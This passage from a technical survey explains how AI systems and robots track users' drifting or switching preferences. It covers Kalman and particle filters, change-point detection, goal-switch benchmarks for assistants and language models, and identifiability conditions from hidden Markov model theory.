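Suppose that θ changes each night by a random amount with variance q, and that each morning a remark by the user reveals θ plus an error with variance r. If P is the variance of yesterday's belief and y is what the remark suggests, then:

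1. The prediction step leaves the mean unchanged and raises the variance to P⁻ = P + q.
2. The filter computes the gain, K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r), which is the weight that the new remark deserves.
3. The update moves the mean by K · (y − mean) and lowers the variance to (1 − K)P⁻.

With no drift and a very vague starting belief, the variance after n remarks is r/n, which goes to zero. With drift it settles where a night adds as much variance as a remark removes. Setting the new variance equal to the old gives

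P² + qP − qr = 0

With q = 0.04 and r = 1, the solution is P = (−0.04 + √0.1616)/2, or about 0.181. Even with unlimited remarks, the estimate of a drifting preference is therefore only as precise as an estimate of a fixed preference from five or six remarks.

The gain also settles at 0.181, so each remark moves the estimate 18% of the way towards it. Neither the gain nor the variance depends on what the user says, whereas in the tea-and-coffee filter an unexpected gesture lowers the assistant's confidence. If the user's taste jumps by 5 units, the estimate is still off by about 4.1 on average after the next remark, nearly ten times the standard deviation of 0.43 that the Kalman filter computes for its own error. The filter therefore suits a preference that drifts in small steps, because after a jump it underestimates its error for a while.

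The next table shows what happens when the designer gets the drift variance wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true value is 0.04 in every row.

| Assumed drift variance | Error variance the filter computes | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Assuming too little drift is the worse mistake here. The estimate lags so far behind the preference that its actual error variance is about 50 times what the filter computes, so an assistant relying on the filter would be badly overconfident. Assuming too much drift wastes old evidence, but at worst the estimate is simply the latest remark, with an error variance of 1. If the filter assumes no drift at all, its error has no limit and grows for as long as the preference keeps drifting.

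### Windows and forgetting factors

A designer without a transition model can still give old data less weight. The simplest method is a sliding window, which uses only the last W observations. It treats the preference as constant within the window and earlier observations as uninformative. It also has to store the W observations and usually has to recompute the estimate as the window moves.

In the coffee-strength example, the best window is nine mornings long and gives an error variance of 0.212, a little worse than the Kalman filter's 0.181. A window of three mornings gives 0.356, mostly because of noise in the remarks. A window of 100 gives 1.32, mostly because of lag, and is worse than relying on this morning's remark alone.

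A forgetting factor is a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the weight of every past observation at each step. The method needs almost no memory because it only keeps a running total. A factor of 0.819 gives exactly the settled Kalman filter of the example, in which a remark loses half its weight about every three and a half days. A designer who chooses a forgetting factor is therefore assuming a drift rate, knowingly or not.

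*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses recency weights to model how people's responses change as they get used to a robot. Giving old data too much weight makes the estimates lag behind the person, while giving it too little discards useful data and makes the estimates more variable. In the paper's test, a decay rate learned from the data did almost as well as the true one, though learning a rate of change raises other problems.

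If the preference drifts in a steady direction, the assistant can correct old data instead of discarding it. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the direction and speed of drift from a recent window, then shifts each older observation to where it would be if made today. The correction is less reliable over longer periods, so the method also gives older observations less weight. If the trend reverses, the method will shift them the wrong way until the window reflects the new direction.

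### Looking for the moment of change

A window or forgetting factor discards data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. Liakoni and colleagues simulated a leaky integrator, a filter with a fixed rate of forgetting, and found that no single rate worked well both just after a change and in the long periods between changes.

Change-point detection forgets mainly when the data look surprising. It assumes that the preference stays put for a while and then jumps. For a jump to a value drawn afresh from the starting distribution, Liakoni and colleagues show that the exact filter is a mixture of two beliefs:

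new belief = (1 − γ) · (old belief, updated on the new observation) + γ · (starting belief, updated on the new observation)

The first part assumes that nothing has changed, and the second starts again with only the latest observation. The weight on starting again is

γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

where p_c is the probability of a fresh draw at each step, and S measures surprise. S is the probability of the observation under the starting belief, divided by its probability under the current belief.

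The tea-and-coffee filter can be written this way too. A fresh draw picks the same drink half the time, so a switching rate of 0.1 corresponds to p_c = 0.2. If the belief in coffee is at its ceiling of 0.9645, another coffee gesture has a surprise of 0.64 and gives the fresh start a weight of 0.14, while a tea gesture has a surprise of 2.26 and gives it a weight of 0.36. The tea gesture lowers the belief in coffee to 0.63, the same value that the predict and update steps produce.

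With two possible drinks, the belief is always a single number. If θ can take any value, the exact filter has to keep a separate belief for every possible date of the last change, so its memory and computing time grow with every step. Practical versions keep only the most probable dates, for example the top 20.

Like any filter, the method is sensitive to the assumed rate of change, p_c. If p_c is too low, the method needs a long run of contrary evidence before it discards the old belief, and if p_c is too high, it repeatedly resets in response to ordinary slips. It also handles gradual drift poorly, because a preference can move a long way without any single observation being surprising.

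### Particle filters

A Kalman filter can represent only one best guess with some spread around it. An assistant may instead believe that the user likes either very strong or very weak coffee and nothing in between. A particle filter can represent a belief of any shape, using a collection of specific guesses, called particles. At each step:

1. The filter moves every particle at random, as the transition of θ prescribes.
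2. It weights each particle by how probable the person's action would be if that guess were true.
3. It draws a new collection from the old one, so that likely guesses are copied and unlikely ones tend to disappear. Many versions do this only when a few particles have most of the weight.

To use a particle filter, the designer only needs to simulate changes in θ and calculate the probability of an action. The computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, and a θ with many components may need a very large number of them. If the assumed drift is too low, the particles soon become near-copies of a few old guesses. After a switch, there may be no particle near the new preference, and reweighting cannot create one. If the assumed drift is too high, the particles scatter so widely at each step that the filter mostly reflects the latest action.

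In the particle filter that Liakoni and colleagues tested, each particle is instead a guess about when the changes occurred, and the filter computes the belief about θ exactly, given that guess. They compared this version with others on 30 combinations of noise level and change rate, using ten simulated sequences of at least 100,000 steps for each. With 20 particles, its mean squared error exceeded the exact filter's by at most 0.033, where the hidden value had a variance of 1. It was also close to exact on a second task, estimating the probabilities of five outcomes.

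### Learning from corrections

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, applied a Kalman filter to a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. θ is again a list of weights, here on passing over the user's laptop and on crossing a table. The robot shows its planned path, the person corrects it, and the robot compares the features of the corrected path with those of its own. Earlier robots moved every weight by a fixed learning rate times the difference in the corresponding feature. Losey and O'Malley replaced the learning rate with the Kalman gain

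K = (P + M) Hᵀ [ H(P + M)Hᵀ + N ]⁻¹

Here P is the robot's uncertainty about the weights, M is the drift assumed between corrections, and N is the noise in the corrections. H measures how much the features of the ideal path change when the weights change. If the laptop is far from any sensible path, H is close to zero for the laptop's weight, and the robot learns almost nothing about that weight from a correction.

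Because the variance does not depend on what the person does, the robot can work out in advance which situation it would learn most from. Losey and O'Malley used this to choose among 48 arrangements of starting point, laptop and table. Their simulated person moved only the point on the path that was most wrong, which breaks the filter's assumption about noise. The robot using the Kalman filter still learned faster than one using the older method, whose learning rate they had matched to the filter's average gain. Choosing the arrangements helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and had to learn the other.

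Losey and O'Malley describe preferences as "noisily constant", because people may not know exactly what they want and may change their preferences without meaning to. But in the simulations, the true weights stayed at +1 and −1. The results therefore show that tracking uncertainty speeds up learning of a fixed preference, but not how well the filter follows a changing one.

In *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (2020), Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University modelled a preference that changes. Their robot runs inverse reinforcement learning on short windows of a teammate's behaviour and uses each estimate to update a belief about the reward parameters. It allows for both slow drift and sudden changes of intent, and flags a sudden change when a belief differs sharply from the previous one. In a simulated environment, the method tracked the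 changing parameters, detected the changes of intent and improved the team's performance. Short windows exclude old behaviour, but they also base each estimate on few actions, so some of the difference between successive beliefs will be noise. Robots whose users switch between a few known goals need a more specific model of switching.

### Preferences with modes

Some preferences move back and forth between a few recognisable states. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the example of a driver who is usually patient but turns competitive when another car cuts in. The driver has a small set of modes, each with its own reward weights. A matrix G gives the natural tendency to move from one mode to another, and recent experience tilts those probabilities:

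P(m' | m, ξ) ∝ G(m, m') · exp( U_m'(ξ) )

ξ is the stretch of driving that the person has just been through, and U_m'(ξ) scores how much better off they think they would have been in mode m'. Suppose G gives a calm driver a 10% chance of turning competitive. If being cut off makes the competitive mode look better by 2 units, the chance rises to 45%. When the assistant is the one driving, its own choices affect what the person has just been through, so this is a form of influenced drift.

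A learner with only one set of weights would misread such a driver. If the driver chose to give way and then, asked about the same situation again, chose to block the other car, the learner would treat the difference as noise. Bıyık therefore asks questions in sequence. Each sequence opens with a clip that sets the mood, and then the person chooses between two continuations. The next choice begins where the preferred continuation ended. The order of the answers gives evidence about how one mode leads to another, which separate questions do not provide.

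### Forgetting only what has changed

A user may start to want longer answers from a chatbot without caring less about accuracy. Most windows and forgetting factors would discard the evidence about accuracy along with the evidence about length, and the system would have to relearn both.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's system, PEARL, forgets more selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error is larger than that average, the system restores uncertainty along the combination of features that produced the error and leaves its confidence unchanged elsewhere. The added uncertainty grows with the square of the error but never exceeds the uncertainty the system had before seeing any data.

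The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to replies from 21 language models, and simulated the preference changes. When preferences changed moderately, PEARL scored 4.0 points above a system that always picked the reply with the highest predicted rating, and 2.5 points above the best competing neural method. It beat windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the highest prediction. The restoring step ran in around 40% of interactions, so it must often have responded to ordinary errors as well as real changes.

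Even a good filter can track a change only through the feedback it receives. *PREFER* (2026) personalises summaries of product reviews and tests this with a simulated user whose interest gradually shifts from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system lagged behind the shift because feedback comes only after each summary. The version that chose its material partly at random recovered better. The other tended to keep selecting material that suited the old preference, which gave the user fewer chances to reveal the new one.

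### Drift as a numerical device

A filter can include a drift term even when no one's preference is changing. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a Kalman filter to train a neural network that predicts which of two robot movements a person would prefer. The network has too many parameters for the filter to handle directly, so they run the filter on 200 combinations of those parameters. The filter learns from each answer once and then discards it, while the competing methods reprocess all earlier answers after every new one.

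The filter was compared with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. It took about 12 minutes, while two of the others took 355 and 780 minutes. It learned significantly faster per question than three of the methods, and about as fast as the fourth, which took the longest to run.

The filter assumes that the parameters drift between questions with a variance of 0.0001. Zhou and Biyik chose this value to keep the network from fitting early answers too closely. Much larger values stopped the network from learning, and tiny ones made the calculation unstable. Over 60 questions the assumed variance adds up to 0.006, less than a tenth of the starting variance of 0.07, so the filter allows for little real change in preference. The simulated person in the main tests had a fixed reward function and answered roughly 5–15% of questions wrongly. Zhou and Biyik suggest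 that the method could adapt to changing data, but these tests measure how efficiently it learns a fixed preference.

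## Users who change their goal mid-task

The assistant has many mornings to catch up when the tea drinker's preference changes overnight, but only a few minutes when a cook changes their mind halfway through a meal. In that time it must notice the change, work out the new goal from a handful of actions, and decide what to do with the work already done for the old one. Often nobody announces the change. *I've Changed My Mind* gives the example of a bricklayer who moves indoors to put up drywall when it rains. The site is too noisy for conversation, so the robot that has been mixing mortar must work out what has happened from the tools the bricklayer reaches for next.

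### Steering an arm towards a goal that may change

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built a filter for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. It follows the same predict-and-update pattern as the tea-and-coffee filter, but with more goals. In its model, a user who might want any of n objects keeps the same goal at each time step with probability 1 − Δ, and switches to each of the others with probability Δ/(n − 1). They set Δ to 0.1.

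The filter draws evidence from the joystick command, which it interprets with a Boltzmann model, and from the distance between the hand and each object. It averages its observations over two seconds so that a brief correction doesn't look like a new goal, but this also delays its response to a real change.

The robot's share of the motion command depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot adds nothing when the gap is below 0.3. Its share grows with the gap between 0.3 and 0.9, and is 70% above that.

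Suppose there are four objects on the table, and the robot is certain the user wants the cup. The user then turns towards the bowl, and each new command is five times as likely from someone who wants the bowl as from someone who wants any other object. With Δ = 0.1, and ignoring the two-second averaging, the belief changes as follows.

| Commands since the change | Belief in cup | Belief in bowl | Gap | Robot's help |
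|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Full, towards the cup |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Partial, towards the cup |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.05 | None |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Partial, towards the bowl |

The robot stops helping while it is unsure of the goal, then starts helping with the new one. A filter with Δ = 0 and million-to-one odds in favor of the cup would need nine such commands to reach even odds.

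Taken literally, Δ = 0.1 means that the user changes goal every ten time steps on average. If the controller updates several times a second, that is far more often than people change their minds, so Δ is better understood as the rate at which the controller discounts past evidence than as an estimate of human behaviour.

Twelve novices tested the filter on three fetching tasks and a pouring task. On one extra trial per task, they deliberately changed goal partway through. Jain and Argall compared the filter with a method that scores the whole path since the start, which they trace to several earlier systems, including that of Javdani and colleagues. After a change of goal, the older method was often wrong with high confidence. The filter did significantly better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes (p < 0.01), but the two methods did not differ significantly in how much of the time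 they identified the right goal. People also finished faster with the filter's help than without help (p < 0.001).

### A transition term that the tests never used

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) includes goal changes in its model of a household helper. The helper can see the whole home but not the resident's goal, which makes the model a mixed-observability process. The goal's transition term is p(g' | s, g, a, s'), where a is the helper's action, so the model could in principle represent influenced drift as well as independent drift.

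The experiments did not use this freedom. Each episode had one fixed goal, drawn from 661 possibilities such as setting the table for three people, whether the resident was simulated or one of ten human participants. The results therefore show only how well the helper learns a fixed goal.

The method might partly handle a change of goal. A neural network proposes 20 goals, and a planner predicts the resident's next 15 steps under each one. The helper discards any proposal whose predicted steps do not include what the resident actually does. Once it has discarded all of them, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more. If the resident changed goals, the helper would soon discard the old proposals. But the network makes its proposals by comparing the home now with the home at the start of the episode. If the resident laid out forks and then abandoned dinner, the forks would still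 count as evidence for dinner.

The helper returns objects to their original places when it no longer expects the resident to need them, which would be useful after a real change of mind.

### Noticing that no recipe fits

*I've Changed My Mind* instead describes a robot that explicitly looks for the moment when a person changes goals. The two take turns cooking, and the robot has a list of all the recipes the person might be making. It also has a policy bank, a large collection of valid action sequences for each recipe. The bank is incomplete because many steps can come in any order, which makes the number of possible sequences enormous.

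The robot tracks up to three candidate sequences. Each is a selection of the person's past actions that may all belong to the current recipe. After every new action by the person, the robot does the following:

1. It adds the action to each candidate sequence.
2. It checks whether some recipe in the policy bank includes all the actions in the sequence, in any order.
3. If at least one sequence passes, the robot assumes that the goal has not changed.
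4. If none passes, it concludes that the person has probably switched.

After a user switches goals, the robot has to decide which earlier actions still matter. Fourteen actions have more than 16,000 possible subsets, so the robot orders its search by each action's generality, meaning the number of policies in the bank that include it. It drops the least general actions first, until the remaining ones and the latest action all fit a single recipe. That subset becomes a candidate sequence, and the search continues until the robot has three.

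Suppose the person has fetched berries and turned on the blender, and then does something that no blended recipe includes. Many recipes use berries and fewer use a blender, so the robot disregards the blender action first and keeps the berries as possible evidence about the new dish.

### Leaving the revealing steps to the person

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next action will be informative. For each possible action a, it counts the plausible recipes that a would help with. If F(a) is that count, the cost of a planned sequence falls by F(a) each time the robot takes a turn:

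cost after the robot's action = cost before it − F(a)

The cost function does not depend on the person's turns, so the robot prefers steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a bowl. Nobody can repeat an action in this kitchen, so once the robot has done the shared steps, the person is left with steps that belong to only a few recipes. The researchers call these "differentiating actions".

The robot plans three actions ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each point, and adds up the costs of each candidate sequence. It takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total cost, then plans again. Choosing an action takes 2 to 5 seconds.

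The QMDP rule assigns no value to gathering information. This robot still learns with almost no extra effort, because the steps that help it learn are also useful for most of the recipes it has not ruled out. In a task with few shared steps, it would have to choose between helping and learning.

### Thirty recipes and 870 switches

The researchers tested the method on 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Each recipe could be the first goal and any of the other 29 the second, which gives 870 combinations. The simulated person changed goals at most once per trial, and trials averaged 28.7 steps if the person made no mistakes. The robot estimated the probability of each recipe with a classifier that identified the right one in 86.8% of test sequences.

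The main baseline was Jain and Argall's filter, adapted to cooking. Two other baselines were designed for fixed goals. One steers the person towards critical decision points, where their next choice will reveal most about the goal. The other chooses actions for their expected information gain, with an added reward for helping with the most likely goal.

When the person kept the same goal, the new method and the recursive filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than the other two methods. When the person switched goals, the new method found the new recipe sooner than all three competitors, made its last wrong guess earlier, and was right for a larger share of the task. It also added few unnecessary steps, whereas a robot that did everything wrong could have doubled the length of the task.

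It still outperformed the recursive filter when the simulated person made a mistake 10% of the time. This is a demanding test because the person took about half of the 28.7 steps, so a typical trial had one or two mistakes and only one real switch.

The comparison does not show which part of the method produced the improvement, because the new robot differs from the recursive filter in how it detects a switch, how it uses the user's earlier actions and how it chooses its own.

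The researchers also tried both methods on a real robot, with one of them acting as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and the robot then fetched oatmeal. The recursive filter had identified the smoothie correctly but did not recognize the change until the final step. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew the system.

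### Hidden, forgotten and unlisted goals

Steps that two recipes share can make it hard for the robot to tell that the person has switched recipes, just as they can make it hard to identify a goal that stays fixed. The delay does little harm while the robot also sticks to shared steps, but it becomes harmful if the robot gets ahead of the person and starts on something that only the old recipe needs.

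A method that discounts old evidence quickly has a different weakness. When the cook turns on the blender, the recursive filter all but rules out the parfait, which can then regain probability only through the transition term. With 30 recipes and Δ = 0.1, it gets at most 0.1/29, or about 0.3%, at each step. A stew gets the same, even though the berries already on the counter suit the parfait. The method in *I've Changed My Mind* keeps track of the berries and searches recipes that use them.

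Whether that is an advantage depends on how people switch. In the simulation, all the possible second recipes were equally common, so the berries fetched before the switch did not help predict the next dish. Old actions could help there only because the robot might have detected the switch several actions late, and because the cook did not need to repeat finished steps. Real cooks are probably more likely to choose a dish that uses what they have already taken out. A filter can represent this too, if the transition P(θ' | θ, s) depends on what is on the counter.

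All of these methods mistake a goal that is missing from their list for one that is on it. A filter's probabilities must add up to 1, so unfamiliar behaviour raises the probability of whichever listed goal explains it best. Suppose the tea-and-coffee user wants juice and opens the fridge. If a coffee drinker would do this 2% of the time and a tea drinker 1%, a filter that started at even odds now gives coffee two-to-one odds. The action was improbable under both drinks, which is a sign that the user may want something else, but scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides this. In the recipe method, a dish outside the list makes every candidate sequence fail, and the robot treats this as a switch to another listed dish.

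In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot checks whether any goal it knows can explain the person's input. If none can, it returns control to the person, watches them do the task unaided, and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study, this method outperformed earlier shared-control methods when the person's goal was not on the list, and still performed well when it was. *GUIDER* (2026) relies less on a list of named goals because it assigns probabilities to the feasible grasps.

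### Finding switches in recorded behaviour

A designer may know neither the goals nor what makes people switch between them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer both from recordings. Their method, PRISM, assumes that a fixed number of intentions lie behind the behaviour, each with its own reward function. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, outputs a weight f_k for each intention k. PRISM combines this weight with π_k(a | s), the probability of the recorded action under intention k:

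P(intention k) = f_k · π_k(a | s) / Σ_j f_j · π_j(a | s)

It then trains the network to match these probabilities, re-estimates each reward function from the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats the cycle.

Earlier methods assumed that the chance of a switch depends only on the present situation or on a short, fixed stretch of history, so they miss causes that build up, such as fatigue. In one test, a simulated agent crossed a grid with barriers, and its chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points with each barrier it met, up to 90%. PRISM's estimate of the agent's intention tracked this hidden frustration. PRISM explained the behaviour best overall, though a method that keeps no history came close.

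The mouse data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. They could drink at one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found reward functions that Sheng and colleagues identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. On test recordings, it gave the mice's moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for the best earlier method and 42% for PRISM with a single intention. However, the network's input at each step included the mouse's move at that step, so these scores measure how well PRISM explains a recording, not how well it would predict the next move. The fit kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried, so their choice of three rests partly on their knowledge of the maze.

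The robot data were recordings of people operating an arm by remote control. PRISM divided the recordings into four phases, which the researchers call approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. These are stages of one task. A person who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf has not changed their mind. A switch in PRISM's sense can therefore be a change of subgoal while θ stays the same, and an assistant would be wrong to treat such a switch as a new preference.

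PRISM needs complete recordings, so it cannot yet guide an assistant during a task. It could help a designer find out what tends to come before a switch, and build that into the transition model.

### When the user says so

People can tell a language model that their plans have changed, so detecting the change should be easier. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, now old, on simulated customers who switched from one request to another. On airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 48.6%. But a model can acknowledge a new request and still handle it badly. GPT-4o had a lower overall task score (59.5%) than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (69.9%), which acknowledged 79.2% of the changes.

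In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) describe such a conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's current intent. Their simulated users may reveal a detail they had left out, which gives the assistant more evidence about an unchanged goal; revise a detail, such as moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn; or switch to a related task, such as booking a table. Every conversation ends with the same request as an ordinary test question, so the researchers can score the final answer in the usual way.

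On school mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99% when it received the whole question at once. It scored 96% after two reveals, 97% after two revisions, 87.5% after two switches, and 80.5% after two of each. Switches were also the hardest change to track. When asked what the user currently wanted, the older GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Some models lost little on programming tasks, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 86% to 84%.

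*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which users repeatedly replaced or withdrew instructions. In the hardest version, the share of fully correct answers was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when users stated the final request directly. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%. Conversations with equally many turns but no changes scored 0.734 on average, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while those with changes scored 0.469, so length alone was not the main cause of the drop.

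Tracking the request correctly solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues added a tracker that lists the requirements still in force and removes any conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones. The tracker raised the score on conversations of medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfect list raised it to 0.549, still far below 0.778. Tack and colleagues found the same pattern with database queries. Restating the user's exact intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message.

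In an ideal POMDP, a correct belief makes the old observations unnecessary. These models did worse even with the correct belief, because the old conversation was still in their input. But deleting it would often remove something useful, just as the robot cook would lose track of the berries. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which team Louis Dunbar played for. The assistant finds the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user interrupts to ask how many countries that team has played in. To answer, the assistant has to remember the team but drop the original question. Models trained on one fixed question at a time often looked up the right information for the new question and then answered the old one.

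Thakur and colleagues trained models on searches interrupted by a new question, and deleted any answer a model gave to an earlier question before the search was over. Average accuracy on interrupted searches rose from 11.1% to 31.3% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 36.6% to 44.6% for a newer one with 4 billion. Accuracy on uninterrupted questions did not fall. An extra reward for reasoning that moved closer to the new question raised the smaller model's accuracy to 39.6% but made almost no difference to the larger model's.

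An assistant that acts on the world may also have to undo earlier actions when the user's request changes. For example, it may need to remove an item it has already put in a shopping basket. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark with nearly the same title as Zhang's, users add to, revise or retract their requests while web agents are working on shopping sites, forums and maps.

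## Telling a changed preference from noise and error

When a tea drinker points at the coffee pot, their preference may have changed. They may also have pointed at the wrong pot by mistake, misjudged which drink they would enjoy, or only just discovered that they like coffee. A filter can compare how likely some of these explanations are, but only after a designer has chosen values for how often preferences switch and how reliable the gestures are. This leaves open whether those values could be estimated from behaviour alone.

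Whether an observer can tell a changed preference from noise and error is a question of identifiability. A quantity in a model is identifiable if any two different values give different probabilities for what an observer can see. If two values give every possible record the same probability, the observer can't tell them apart, however much data they collect.

### Why pairs of mornings are not enough

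Suppose a company has records from many users of the tea-and-coffee assistant, half of whom wanted coffee at the start and half tea. Coffee counts as +1 and tea as −1, for both the preference and the gesture. Gestures are right 80% of the time, so the average gesture is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when a user wants coffee and −0.6 when a user wants tea. A preference stays the same overnight with probability 0.9, so the product of today's and tomorrow's preferences averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For preferences two nights apart, the product averages 0.8² = 0.64.

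The covariance of two gestures measures how strongly they go together. Here the average gesture is zero, so the covariance is simply the average of the product:

one day apart: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288

two days apart: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.230

Suppose instead that nobody's preference changes and that gestures are right with probability a. The covariance is then (2a − 1)² at any distance, which equals 0.288 when a is about 0.77. A drifting preference with 80% accuracy and a fixed one with 77% accuracy therefore give the same probabilities for any two consecutive gestures. A company that stored only such pairs could not tell the two cases apart, however many users it had.

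Records that cover more days can separate them.

| Days between gestures | Covariance, 80% accuracy and h = 0.1 | Covariance, 77% accuracy and no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.288 |

The covariance over d days is (2a − 1)² · (1 − 2h)^d. Dividing the two-day covariance by the one-day covariance cancels the accuracy term, (2a − 1)², and leaves 1 − 2h. Here the ratio is 0.8, so h = 0.1.

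The difference is small at first. With three consecutive mornings per user, it takes about 1,300 users before the expected gap between the two covariances is twice its sampling error. If the third observation comes ten days after the first, about 120 users are enough. (In one user's long record, drift is easier to spot. A user with a fixed preference points to the same drink on about 77% of mornings for ever, while a user whose preference drifts eventually starts pointing mostly to the other one.)

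If h = 0.5, every covariance is zero. The preference is then a fresh coin toss each night, so the gestures are coin tosses too, whatever their accuracy. A user with a settled preference who gestures at random produces statistically the same record, so no observer can tell drift from pure noise in this case.

Economists who estimate firms' productivity have a similar problem. According to *Under-Identification of Structural Models Based on Timing and Information Set Assumptions* (2023), a standard condition on the data can have two solutions, the true persistence of productivity and the persistence of firms' demand for inputs. As with the gestures, using more features of the data may rule out the false solution.

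### Three observations in a row

The tea-and-coffee example is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state follows a Markov chain and each observation depends only on the current state. A general theorem covers such models. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the probabilities of three consecutive observations determine both how the hidden state switches and how noisy the observations are. Their conditions are:

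- The number of hidden states is known.
- The chain is stationary, meaning that the states start in proportions that switching leaves unchanged.
- The transition matrix has full rank. With two drinks, this means that today's preference carries some information about tomorrow's, so it fails only at h = 0.5.
- No state's distribution of observations is a weighted combination of the others'. With two drinks, this fails only when the accuracy is 0.5.

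Three is enough because, given the middle morning's preference, the gestures before, on and after that morning are independent of each other, so they act as three separate clues to that preference. The theorem concerns the exact probabilities of all possible triples, which an observer can only estimate from many triples, so it does not mean that three gestures from one user are enough.

The last condition can fail if there are more preferences than kinds of gesture. Suppose some users want juice and, having nothing to point at, gesture equally often towards the kettle and the coffee pot. Their gestures look like an even mixture of a tea drinker's and a coffee drinker's, so the theorem no longer applies. Longer records often help. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that, for almost all parameter values, a run of 2r − 1 observations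 is enough for r hidden states, which would be five mornings for three drinks.

The three-observation theorem also assumes stationarity. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) relies on the theorem but calls this assumption "strong and unrealistic in practice". For instance, people who have just bought a coffee machine probably want coffee more often at first than they will later. Identifiability results that don't assume stationarity need a much longer run of observations.

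Even when every condition holds, the theorem identifies the states only up to a swap of their labels. In the example, the covariances give (2a − 1)² = 0.36, so a could be 0.8 or 0.2. Ruling out 0.2 requires the assumption that people mostly point at the drink they want.

### A latent context from four steps

Most assistants observe the state of the world as well as the person's actions, and both may depend on something hidden. In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) study a hidden quantity called a latent context, such as the wind acting on a simulated robot or the speed the robot is supposed to reach. The context changes by itself, so this is independent drift.

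Let x be the state and action at one step. Their theorem covers windows of four consecutive steps: two before the moment of interest, that moment, and one after it. Under three assumptions, the probabilities of such windows determine what an observer should believe about the context at that moment, up to a one-to-one relabelling. The assumptions are:

1. The next step depends on the past only through the present state, action and context.
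2. The observations vary enough that different distributions of the inputs always lead to different distributions of the outputs.
3. The context changes how each step depends on the step before it.

The third assumption uses a ratio. Take two possible previous steps, w and w̄, and two possible current steps, x and x̄:

k(c) = [ p(x | w, c) · p(x̄ | w̄, c) ] / [ p(x̄ | w, c) · p(x | w̄, c) ]

For any two different contexts, there must be some choice of steps for which k differs.

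Feng and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which is true for wind because wind changes how a robot's position follows from its previous position. It may not be true for preferences. In the tea-and-coffee example, today's gesture depends only on today's preference, so p(x | w, c) equals p(x | c). Everything in the ratio then cancels, and k equals 1 for both drinks. The same happens whenever a preference affects only which action the person chooses, and not how the world responds to that action. The theorem does not cover these cases, although the three-observation theorem may.

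Feng and colleagues relate their assumptions to those of an earlier theorem by the economists Hu and Shum, which has a similar limitation. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) points out that the theorem can identify a person's fixed hidden type only if the type affects both the person's choices and how their situation develops.

The fourth observation comes after the moment of interest, so an assistant that has to act now doesn't have it yet. In tests on a simulated running robot in changing wind, the system estimated the wind less accurately without a later step. Feng and colleagues therefore have it predict the next step and use the prediction instead. The error in the wind estimate was 0.18 with predicted steps and 0.12 with real ones. In their main comparison of planners, the wind could change at every step, but the targets that determined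 the reward changed only between episodes, so those results are better evidence about tracking a drifting environment than a drifting goal.

### What more data cannot fix

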